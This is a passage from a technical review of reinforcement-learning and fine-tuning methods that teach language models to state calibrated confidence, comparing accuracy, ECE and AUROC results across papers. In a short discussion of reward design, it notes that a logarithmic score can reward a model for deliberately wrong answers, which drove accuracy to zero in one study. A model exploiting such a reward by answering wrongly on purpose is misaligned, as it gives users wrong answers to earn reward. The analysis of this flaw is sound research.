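This is the RLCR reward, since 2*q* − *q*² equals 1 − (1 − *q*)². RLCR and the hybrid therefore differ in how much weight they give to demanding users. The hybrid gives more weight to users with high thresholds, for whom a confident mistake is penalized most, so it penalizes overconfidence more.

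Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted average over thresholds, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. A developer who knows how serious mistakes are for the intended users could choose the weights to match.

Wu and colleagues also tried weights concentrated on thresholds near 0 and 1, which give a logarithmic score. They clipped the confidence and scaled the reward so that right and wrong answers both get 0 at the lowest permitted confidence. The reward therefore passes the test for deliberate mistakes over the permitted range of confidence. Accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, was 36% with this reward, the same as with ordinary training on correctness.

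### From mathematics to obscure facts

With the RLCR reward, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 math problems. Accuracy on BeyondAIME was 40%, compared with 36% after ordinary PPO training. AUROC was 0.90 instead of 0.79, and ECE was 0.18 instead of 0.56. (They used a version of ECE that smooths the data instead of sorting it into bins.)

They then tested the same model, without further training, on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions. The table includes three large commercial models from 2025, which stated their confidence when asked. PPO trains a second network, the "critic", alongside the model to predict the model's reward, and this prediction can also serve as a confidence figure.

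| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained stated confidence | 6% | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 3% | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Grok-4 | 49% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

Wu and colleagues say the result proves that "calibration is a learnable skill independent of factual knowledge". The AUROC supports part of this claim, because a model trained only on mathematics became noticeably better at recognizing which of its factual answers were right. But some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general. Ordinary PPO also raised AUROC on BeyondAIME, from 0.72 to 0.79, and the SimpleQA results don't include that model.

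The model's calibration was poor. It was right 6% of the time and had an ECE of 0.46, so its average stated confidence was about 50% if it was overconfident throughout. Stating 50% on every question would have given a slightly better ECE (0.44) and a much better Brier score (0.25). The model's ECE was similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's but clearly worse than Grok-4's, though Wu and colleagues call it comparable to both.

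The critic had the best ECE on BeyondAIME (0.06) but one of the worst on SimpleQA. Damani and colleagues' separate classifiers had shown the same pattern. The critic still ranked the SimpleQA answers slightly better than the stated confidence did, so only its calibration failed to carry over.

### Betting on answers that are already fixed

A model can't earn a better confidence reward by giving a worse answer if its answer is fixed before confidence training begins. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way. It describes confidence as a bet, where higher confidence brings a larger reward if the answer is right and a much larger penalty if it is wrong.

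The model bets a whole number from 0 to 10, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Bani-Harouni and colleagues keep that probability at 0.001 or above to avoid an infinite loss. Before rescaling, a wrong answer scores ln 0.1, or −2.3, with a bet of 9 and −6.9 with a bet of 10. A right answer gains only about 0.1 from the higher bet, so betting 10 instead of 9 raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is about 98% or more.

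A logarithmic score can reward a model for answering wrong on purpose. An answer with a 90% chance of being right scores −0.33 on average when the model reports its confidence honestly, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence loses almost nothing. When Tan and colleagues trained a model's answers and confidence together on this score alone, accuracy fell to zero.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this outcome by having the model write an answer first, treating that answer as part of the prompt, and rewarding only the confidence that followed. Their abstract contrasts the method with earlier ones that "decouple confidence estimation from response generation", but their training also separates the two. The same weights produce both, so training on confidence could still change the answers indirectly. However, accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63% for Llama-3-8B and moved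 by less than two points for four other models. The objection to the logarithmic score therefore doesn't apply to this experiment, though it would apply if the same reward were used to train answers. The separation also means that the training can't improve the answers.

Training on TriviaQA lowered the Llama model's ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86 on new questions from that dataset. Bani-Harouni and colleagues then tested the model on two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA and MedQA (medical exam questions). The table's last column gives the ECE from always stating 63% confidence, which matches the model's accuracy on TriviaQA.

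| Test set | Accuracy after training | ECE | AUROC | ECE, constant 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 72% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.09 |
| MedQA | 52% | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 0.11 |

The constant does as well as the betting method on MedQA and much better on CommonsenseQA, so the method's improvement on MedQA is less impressive than it looks. The method kept some ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, though much less than on trivia. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity had matched the betting method's calibration on TriviaQA, but it ranked answers hardly better than chance on both new sets, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55.

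Bani-Harouni and colleagues also took a model trained to rate single answers and had it rate each item in a list of answers. ECE fell from 0.53 before training to 0.18, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.66. Training on lists directly gave 0.11 and 0.73, so single-answer training achieved most of the calibration gain from list training but only about half of the ranking gain.

### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

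In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) train answers and confidence at the same time but reward them separately. The reasoning and answer tokens receive only a correctness reward, and the confidence tokens receive only a confidence reward. This removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because a wrong answer always lowers the only reward that the answer tokens receive.

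Ma and colleagues argue for separating accuracy and calibration because the two goals pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. If right answers tend to have higher confidence, strengthening right answers also strengthens high confidence, which makes the overconfidence worse. They express this as a theorem about gradients, the directions in which each goal would change the model's weights. However, their formula treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target, while training also raises accuracy and so narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. For a model that states nearly the same confidence every time, this narrowing effect is larger, so the conflict is less general than the theorem suggests.

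Their confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The model writes eight responses to each question, and the target mixes the share of the eight that are right with the result of the response itself:

$$R_c = -\bigl|\,q - [\lambda \bar{y} + (1-\lambda)y]\,\bigr|.$$

Here *ȳ* is the share of right responses and λ sets the mixture. Tan and colleagues object that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose λ is one half and 60% of the responses to a question are right. The target is 80% for right responses and 30% for wrong ones. If the model can't tell them apart, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 80%, so the reward favors overconfidence. If 40% were right, the same calculation would favor stating 20%.

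Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence under their method equals the model's accuracy, but the proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. Setting λ to 1, which uses only the group's share, would largely remove the distortion. But every response to a question would then have the same target, so training wouldn't teach the model to be less confident in its bad attempts than in its good ones.

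They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems and averaged the results over five competition-style tests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.13 |
| Separate rewards, group share only | 60.5% | 0.21 |
| Separate rewards, own result only | 58.7% | 0.14 |
| Same confidence reward, not separated | 57.3% | 0.26 |

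The method worked well despite the flaw in its reward. Its ECE was only slightly lower than RLCR's, but it was about four points more accurate, and its confidence scores were often better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On MATH-500, the largest test set, AUROC was 0.86 for the separate rewards and 0.78 for RLCR.

The last row of the table shows that separation clearly helped with this particular confidence reward. But RLCR also combines its two goals in one reward and had an ECE of 0.14, so combining them doesn't necessarily ruin calibration.

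The evidence that RLCR sacrifices accuracy is also mixed. Ma and colleagues compare it with GRPO's accuracy of 60.4%, which they measured without asking the model for its confidence. When the GRPO model also had to state its confidence, it was only about a point ahead of RLCR. RLCR's largest loss was on the 2024 AIME, where it scored 33% and GRPO 40%, but that contest has only 30 problems. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, RLCR lowered accuracy by at most about two points on any dataset. But on one programming test, Ma and colleagues measured accuracy of 32% with GRPO, 27% with RLCR and 31% with separate rewards.

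They tested the math models only on mathematics and trained new models on programming problems for the programming tests. Their results therefore show that separate rewards can protect accuracy on the kinds of problems the models were trained on, but not whether the confidence learned this way carries over to another subject.

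## Calibration on harder problems, obscure facts and future events

A model's confidence should fall as much as its accuracy when it moves from problems it usually solves to problems it usually fails. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measured both in Qwen3-8B after RLCR training on mathematics. The model's accuracy fell by 39.1% from MATH-500 to the harder MinervaMath, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

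From MATH-500 to MinervaMath, the model's accuracy fell 39.0 percentage points, from 90.8% to 51.8%. Its confidence fell only a quarter as far, by 9.7 points, from about 84% to about 75%. Confidence on MinervaMath was therefore 23.0 points above accuracy. (The 9.7% fall in confidence can't be relative, because confidence on MATH-500 would then have been 8 points below accuracy, and the model's ECE of 0.075 rules out a gap that large.)

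### Why models rarely try low confidence

The paper attributes the problem to the confidence that models state before reinforcement learning begins. It reports on ten responses per question, sampled from three open models on DeepScaleR, a large collection of math problems. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, and they mostly stated a few high values even when their answers were wrong.

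Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence in 99 responses out of 100 and 30% in the other. Stating 30% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.57 for stating 90%. But if training samples eight responses per question, about 92% of those groups won't include a response that states 30%.

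The paper expresses this as a formula for how strongly training pushes on each possible confidence figure. Let π*ᵢ* be the probability that the model states figure *i*, *uᵢ* the expected reward for stating it, and *J* the model's average reward. The push on that figure's raw score, η*ᵢ*, is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

In the example, the push towards 30% is 0.0036. If the model stated the two figures equally often, the push would be 0.09, 25 times as strong. The formula treats the raw scores for each situation as independent, but in a real network, training on one question also changes the confidence on others. Low confidence could therefore spread faster than the formula implies.

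During training with RLCR and two similar methods, each set of eight responses to a question contained fewer than 5.3 different confidence figures on average. AUROC fell during the same training, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

By contrast, RLCR raised average AUROC on new math problems from 0.72 to 0.82. A likely reason for the difference is that training kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, which removed the easiest contrast, between questions the model always solves and those it never solves. RLCR may have taught the model to recognize hard questions but not to tell which of its attempts at a given question had failed.

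The concentrated starting point may not be the only cause of the overconfidence. The paper's description of GRPO includes division by the standard deviation, which can also produce overconfidence. Damani and colleagues left this division out of the original RLCR.

### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

CalibSFT adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so that the model starts with a wide range of confidence figures. It has four steps:

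1. Sample 50 responses to each of about 37,000 training questions, grade them, and calculate the share that are right. Then discard responses that are unfinished or badly formatted.
2. Replace the confidence in each remaining response with a target that gives equal weight to that share and to the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong).
3. Draw the same number of responses, 349, for each of 100 target values. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
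4. Fine-tune the model to write the target confidence after every response, but to reproduce the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right.

The last step solves a problem that spoiled Cacioli's first experiment, where removing wrong answers also removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. CalibSFT keeps those examples without teaching the model to copy bad reasoning. It also averages the loss separately over the confidence tokens and the reasoning tokens, because otherwise the few confidence tokens would barely affect the loss. In a version that trained on all the text, separate averaging lowered ECE on math problems from 0.28 to 0.17.

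Ma and colleagues used the same kind of mixed target, but their reward was based on the plain distance between the stated confidence and the target, which could distort confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, the best single confidence to state for a question is still the share of correct responses, because the targets average to that share.

The paper proves this last point, but the proof doesn't fully cover the fine-tuning because it concerns a score given to a single number, while fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce digits. If the targets for a question are 80% for right responses and 30% for wrong ones, a model that couldn't tell them apart would learn to write 80% some of the time and 30% the rest. Sampling equal numbers of examples with each target also changes the average, as the paper acknowledges.

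### Results on sixteen benchmarks

The tests were eight sets of math problems and eight sets covering factual questions, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B. "Separate rewards" is Ma and colleagues' method.

| Training | Math: accuracy | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
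| RLVR | 64% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 44% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT alone | 59% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Separate rewards | 65% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 44% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then separate rewards | 65% | 0.10 | 0.85 | 45% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

On mathematics, starting RLCR from CalibSFT improved both calibration and ranking. On MinervaMath, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.12 and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.73. Across math datasets, the correlation between average confidence and average accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

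Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone made the model worse at ranking its answers than the original model. Reinforcement learning then raised its ranking performance above the original level. Across the paper's five reinforcement learning methods, starting from CalibSFT instead of the original model raised out-of-domain AUROC by 0.01 to 0.05 and reduced ECE by much more.

The model trained with CalibSFT and RLCR solved about 72% of new DeepScaleR problems. If it had stated 72% confidence on every question outside mathematics, its average ECE would have been 0.29. It did much better than this, with an ECE of 0.18, while the model trained with RLCR but without CalibSFT did not. However, stating 50% every time would also have given an ECE of 0.18, and a Brier score of 0.25, only slightly worse than the model's 0.23.

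The remaining calibration errors were largest on short factual questions. On three sets where the model answered only 21% to 25% correctly, CalibSFT reduced RLCR's ECE from 0.48–0.56 to 0.31–0.36. On NQOpen, one of these sets, average confidence could still have been as high as 55%, with accuracy at 24%. ECE fell by a larger proportion on logic puzzles, from 0.29 to 0.08.

Calibration could also get worse where the model's previous confidence happened to match its accuracy, as in earlier experiments on TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA. On DROP, a reading-comprehension set that the model answers correctly about 80% of the time, CalibSFT raised the ECE of the separate-rewards method from 0.02 to 0.14, but it also raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76.

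One test measured the practical effect of these gains by having the system answer only when its confidence was above a threshold. It set the threshold on graded questions from the test domains so that, with high probability, at most 20% of its answers would be wrong. Outside mathematics, no threshold met this condition for any of the five methods when they started from the original model, so the system could answer nothing. After CalibSFT, it could answer between 17% and 23% of the questions. If its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered about 55%.

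The improvements were stable when the researchers repeated two of the methods with three random seeds. They also appeared in a second model, Gemma4-E2B, where RLCR lowered ECE on all three non-math sets tested.

It's less clear that a wider range of confidence figures caused the improvements. The researchers also fine-tuned a model without balancing the targets. It used the equivalent of about 3 confidence figures, compared with 30 for the balanced model, yet it had a slightly better Brier score and AUROC on math before reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report results for reinforcement learning starting from this model. Those results would help separate the benefit of a wide range from the benefit of better confidence at the start.

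CalibSFT also gives the model more training. The fine-tuning itself takes little computation, but sampling and grading the 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for a run of RLCR. Developers can reuse the responses with other methods, and using ten responses per question took only about 32 GPU-hours. But the comparison doesn't show how much RLCR would have gained from the same extra computation.

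### Confidence before and after reasoning

CalibSFT combines a question's difficulty and an answer's correctness in one target. In CALIBER, published in June 2026, Finlay and colleagues train a separate confidence figure for each. The model states one figure before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The first has the share of right responses to that question as its target, and the second has the result of the individual response. The reward, apart from a point for correct formatting, is

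$$R = y + \left[1-(q_{\text{before}}-\bar{y})^2\right] + \left[1-(q_{\text{after}}-y)^2\right],$$

where *y* is the response's own result and *ȳ* the share of right responses, as before.

Training with all parts of the reward from the start failed because of the same lack of variety that CalibSFT addresses. Every response to a question has the same target for the first figure. If the model states nearly the same figure in every response, that part of the reward barely differs between them, and the other parts determine which responses training encourages. The first figure then stuck to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained it alone at first, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

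The models were trained only on math problems and tested on GPQA's science questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table uses the confidence the models stated after answering. The constant is the CALIBER model's accuracy on new math problems, 78% for the smaller model and 82% for the larger.

| Model and test set | Accuracy | ECE, constant | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CALIBER |
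|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

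CALIBER beats the constant-confidence baseline on every dataset, which earlier methods often failed to do. On TriviaQA with both models, and on GPQA with the larger one, it also has a better Brier score than a constant set to the true test accuracy. In those cases, the model's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones outweighed its errors in the level of confidence.

The smaller model's result on GPQA is less impressive than its ECE suggests. Training gave the model a suitable overall level of confidence for these questions, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not change. The Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.236 the model would have got by giving its true accuracy as its confidence on every question.

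SimpleQA is different because the models answer only about 5% of its obscure questions correctly, so good calibration requires confidence close to zero on almost all of them. A model that solves most of its training problems has little practice at giving such low confidence. Average confidence was as high as 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one. With the larger model, a method with one mixed target, like that of Ma and colleagues, was better calibrated than CALIBER (ECE of 0.37 against 0.40) but worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.60 against 0.67).

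Finlay and colleagues advise caution about the SimpleQA results because there were few right answers. This seems a minor concern, since they sampled three responses to each of 4,326 questions and about 650 of those responses were right. The GPQA results are probably less certain because they are based on only 198 questions.

Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets to test whether the pairing of figures and targets mattered. The swap raised ECE on all three new sets with both models. On TriviaQA, the larger model's ECE was 0.26 with the targets swapped and 0.11 with them matched. But they describe a first stage of 400 steps for the swapped version, while the larger CALIBER model's first stage lasted only 100, so some of the difference between the larger models may come from the training schedule.

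The second confidence figure, given after the model had reasoned about the question, usually stayed close to the first, given beforehand. On the new datasets, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 4 points when it was wrong.

### Rewards for confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee also ask the model for two confidence figures, but one is for its reasoning and the other for its answer. Their method, RL-ARC, subtracts a penalty from the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, the penalty is for any difference between the two figures. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is for confidence in the reasoning.

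These penalties lower confidence in general. Suppose both have the same weight λ and the answer has probability *p* of being right. If the model chooses its reasoning confidence to earn the most reward, the answer confidence that earns the most is

$$c = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)},$$

which is below *p* unless the outcome is certain. With λ = 1, for example, the model does best by stating 40% for an answer with a 50% chance of being right.

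Such a reward will tend to improve calibration when new questions are harder than the training questions and worsen it when they are easier. After training on mathematics, RL-ARC had a lower average ECE than RLCR on six other datasets for all three models (0.16 against 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.17 against 0.22 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.19 against 0.28 for a Llama model). AUROC improved only for Qwen3-8B, from 0.66 to 0.69.

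*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCM, a training method that estimates the model's confidence at several points during its reasoning. At each point, training interrupts the model and makes it answer several times. A small network is trained to use the model's internal activity to predict what share of those answers are right. The model gets a bonus if the network's predictions are higher at points where most of the answers are right than at points where most are wrong.

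The model trained on math and took tests of programming, logic and science. The table gives its ECE and that of two other methods.

| Method | Source of confidence | LiveCodeBench (programming) | LogiQA (logic) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Stated | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GRPO, correctness reward | Small network | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| RLCM | Small network | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

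RLCM looks far better than RLCR, but mostly because its confidence is read from the model's internal activity instead of its text. An ordinary GRPO model with a similar network did nearly as well on logic and science, so the new reward clearly helped only on programming. The RLCR model may also have been a poor example of its method. It answered 17% of the GPQA questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The comparison doesn't include AUROC, so it can't show whether the reward improved the ranking of answers on new subjects.

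### Sharing confidence among several answers

A model may be overconfident because it considers only the answer it has chosen. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) have the model list every plausible answer and give each a probability. The probabilities must add up to 100%, and for open-ended questions the list includes "None of the above" to cover any other answer. The most probable answer becomes the final one. Reinforcement learning uses the same reward as RLCR, except that a list that doesn't total 100% scores −1. This method addresses a problem Damani and colleagues found with RLCR on new datasets, where a model's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

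Much of the improvement in calibration came without training. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, asking Qwen3-4B for a full list instead of a single confidence figure reduced average ECE from 0.43 to 0.20. After reinforcement learning, average ECE was 0.32 with a single figure and 0.18 with the list. These averages appear to include the training datasets as well as new ones, so they are weak evidence of how well the trained confidence carries over. The untrained result doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that developers can avoid some overconfidence on unfamiliar questions by changing what they ask the model to write.

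### Forecasting future events

Questions about future events can also serve as training data, because their answers eventually become known. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained models on resolved questions about world events. The model's forecast is a probability, so a proper scoring rule can reward it directly, and there is no separate answer that training could teach the model to get wrong.

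However, the methods in this section that use the share of a model's answers that are correct don't transfer easily to future events. A math problem has a fixed answer, so 50 attempts show how often the model solves it. Fifty forecasts of an election only show how much the forecasts vary. The election happens once, so its only direct label is a 1 or a 0, even if the best possible forecast was 60%. The model has to learn to predict 60% from what many different events have in common.

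All the forecasts for an event also share one outcome. Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation produces overconfidence in this setting.

A fair test of forecasting needs events settled after the model's training data ends, because that data may otherwise include the outcomes. Comparisons with a prediction market need the same questions and the same date, since an extra week of news makes forecasting easier. A good result on later events still would not show whether a model trained mostly on elections, for example, could give calibrated forecasts about epidemics.

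## Expressing uncertainty in words and in long answers

Most of the models described so far gave one short answer and one confidence figure. A chatbot's reply often makes several claims, some more doubtful than others, and people expect it to signal doubt with words such as "probably". Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, 2026) trained models to give a confidence figure for every sentence, then had another model turn the figures into phrases. They call the training method RLMF, and the "metacognitive" in its name refers to the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

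RLMF aims for faithful calibration, where the confidence a model expresses matches its internal confidence, even if that internal confidence is misplaced. Earlier methods tried to match a model's confidence to how often it is right.

### When a model is sure of a false answer

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure faithfulness. *MetaFaith* (2025) illustrates it with the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes one claim firmly and another with some doubt. If *d*ₙ is how decisive claim *n* sounds and *g*ₙ is the model's inner confidence in it, both from 0 to 1, the score for a response with *N* claims is

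$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}|d_n - g_n|.$$

Researchers usually estimate inner confidence by sampling more responses and checking how many agree with the claim.

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all 20 samples. "The capital is certainly Sydney" is perfectly faithful to its inner confidence of 100%, but gets the worst possible Brier score. If the model is right on 80% of the questions where all its samples agree, it should state 80% confidence on those questions to be calibrated to correctness, but 100% to be faithful. Steyvers and colleagues compared raw agreement with accuracy-adjusted agreement as training targets and found that the difference can be large in practice.

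The argument for calibrating confidence to correctness is that people act on answers. Knowing that the model would repeat a wrong diagnosis doesn't help a doctor who reads it.

Training and testing for faithfulness require no reference answers, so developers can use questions nobody has graded. Faithfulness tests can also detect a model that states its average accuracy every time, which ECE alone cannot. Finally, faithfulness requires only information the model plausibly has, whereas a model may have no internal sign that a high-confidence answer is wrong.

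If a model becomes less accurate on a new topic but repeats its wrong answers just as consistently, its calibration to correctness gets worse but its faithfulness doesn't change. Good faithfulness on unfamiliar questions is therefore weaker evidence than good calibration that users can rely on the answers. Liu and colleagues say the choice between calibration and faithfulness as a goal should depend on the application.

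### How self-assessment enters the reward

An RLMF model writes a confidence *c*ᵢ after each sentence. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, compares the sentence with other sampled responses to estimate the inner confidence *g*ᵢ. The main reward for a response with *N* sentences is

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left[1-(c_i-g_i)^2\right].$$

This reward has a weight of 12. The rewards for correct answers and for calibration to correctness have a weight of 1 each, and two rewards for correct formatting have a weight of 3 each. Training uses GRPO with 32 responses per question but omits the division by the standard deviation. Omitting it raised faithfulness from 0.72 to 0.78 in a preliminary test.

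The model also rates its own work. A separate prompt shows it the question and its response, and asks how confident it is that the stated figures match its true confidence. Let *P* be its reply, from 0 to 1, and *S* the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of the measured inner confidence. The self-assessment score is

$$Z = 1-(P-S)^2.$$

Training multiplies the faithfulness part of a response's advantage by 1 + *Z* only when the response is more faithful than the average for its group.

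Suppose half the sentences in a response have accurate confidence figures. The multiplier is 2 if the model predicts 50%, and still 1.75 if it predicts 100%. So any response with above-average faithfulness gets most of the boost, and only a small part depends on how well the model judged itself. Some of RLMF's benefit may come from this general boost.

### Results on ten tasks

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3 with reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and works. For each model, they chose the 1,000 questions with the highest self-rated faithfulness and the 1,000 with the lowest. The ten test sets cover factual questions, science, mathematics, language understanding and spotting false statements.

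The table gives average faithfulness, with every level of inner confidence counted equally. It includes the *MetaFaith* prompt, an instruction to hedge according to the model's inner confidence, and a method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) that fine-tunes a model on its own answers with hedges added.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
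|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Same reinforcement learning, no self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, figures | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, phrases | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Prompted commercial models scored lower than RLMF, with 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for GPT-5.

Liu and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for constant or random confidence. A model that always states 100% confidence would get about that score, but one that always states 50% would do much better. If inner confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, it differs from 50% by 25 points on average, so always stating 50% would score 0.75 on one-sentence answers. RLMF scores 8 or 9 points above this, while the commercial models score below it.

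The paper's headline gain of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning is from Qwen3-8B, which was slightly worse after standard training than before it. Liu and colleagues report that standard training frequently produced malformed text. The gain on Llama was 9%. The formula for self-assessment also mattered. With the plain difference between *P* and *S* instead of its square, Llama scored 0.77, the same as with no self-assessment.

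None of the ten tasks was new to the models, because a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning used 200 questions from each, labeled with the model's inner confidence. The paper still presents the results as generalization from a single dataset, PopQA. Results without that stage are a better test of transfer. Llama scored 0.82 on PopQA, 0.81 on SimpleQA and 0.82 on competition math, which is good evidence that faithfulness carried over. Qwen averaged only about 0.69, but it scored 0.65 on PopQA itself, so its main problem was learning the task rather than transferring it.

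Liu and colleagues also say that RLMF preserves calibration to correctness, but their Brier score compares correctness with the model's inner confidence, not with the figures it states. Llama scored 0.26 after RLMF, slightly worse than the 0.24 it would have scored if its confidence had always equaled its average accuracy of 41%. Qwen did better, with 0.19.

### From figures to phrases

In RLMF's second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the response. It is given a list of hedges that suit each sentence's confidence figure and a description of the desired style, and is told not to change the facts. A developer can therefore adapt the wording to a different audience without retraining the model. Human raters preferred the rewritten responses to those from Eikema and colleagues' method at least 95% of the time on diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability.

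The phrases scored almost as well as the numbers on faithfulness. But the same Gemini model inserted the hedges and rated how decisive the sentences sounded, so the phrases' score may partly reflect the model's consistency with itself.

An earlier method taught the model to write the phrases directly. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) had Gemini 1.0 models answer trivia questions and rate their own answers with Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false method. They adjusted these ratings to match observed accuracy, using 1,000 or 2,000 graded answers. They then converted each rating to a phrase, using a table based on a survey of how people interpret such words. For example, "likely" stands for 75% to 86% and "unlikely" for 18% to 39%. They added the phrases to the models' answers and fine-tuned the models on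 the result.

Because of the adjustment, the phrases are meant to reflect how likely an answer is to be correct, not the model's raw internal confidence. They were well calibrated on new questions from the two training datasets, for both pre-trained and post-trained models. Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that a phrase placed earlier changes the answer the model then writes.

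The researchers did not test the fine-tuned models on other datasets. They had planned to include TruthfulQA but dropped it from the training because the models' judgments of their own answers were poorly calibrated there, even after adjustment. The experiment therefore left out questions about common misconceptions, where a model is most likely to be sure of something false.

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that people find words more intuitive than numbers, although participants in Kapoor and colleagues' study did respond to numerical confidence. Words are less precise than numbers, since "chances are about even" covers 40% to 62%. The calibration test converts each phrase back into a number with the same table that produced it, so it can't show whether a particular reader would understand the phrase the same way.

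### Training on the pattern of mistakes

Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tried to take account of repeated mistakes. If a model gets a question wrong in all ten samples, a target based on accuracy is 0%, whether it gave the same wrong answer every time or ten different ones. Their method, CogAlign, sets different targets for the two cases. Let *s* be the share of right answers, *u* the share of refusals, and *H* a measure of how varied the wrong answers are, scaled so that ten different ones give 1. The target is

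$$\begin{cases} 0.25\,(1-u)(1-H) & \text{if } s = 0,\\ s + 0.25\,(1-s)H & \text{if } s > 0, \end{cases}$$

where *H* also counts refusals as a kind of wrong answer in the second case.

CogAlign sets a target of 25% for ten identical wrong answers and 0% for ten different wrong answers. A fully faithful target for the identical answers would be 100%, so CogAlign's targets reflect correctness much more than faithfulness.

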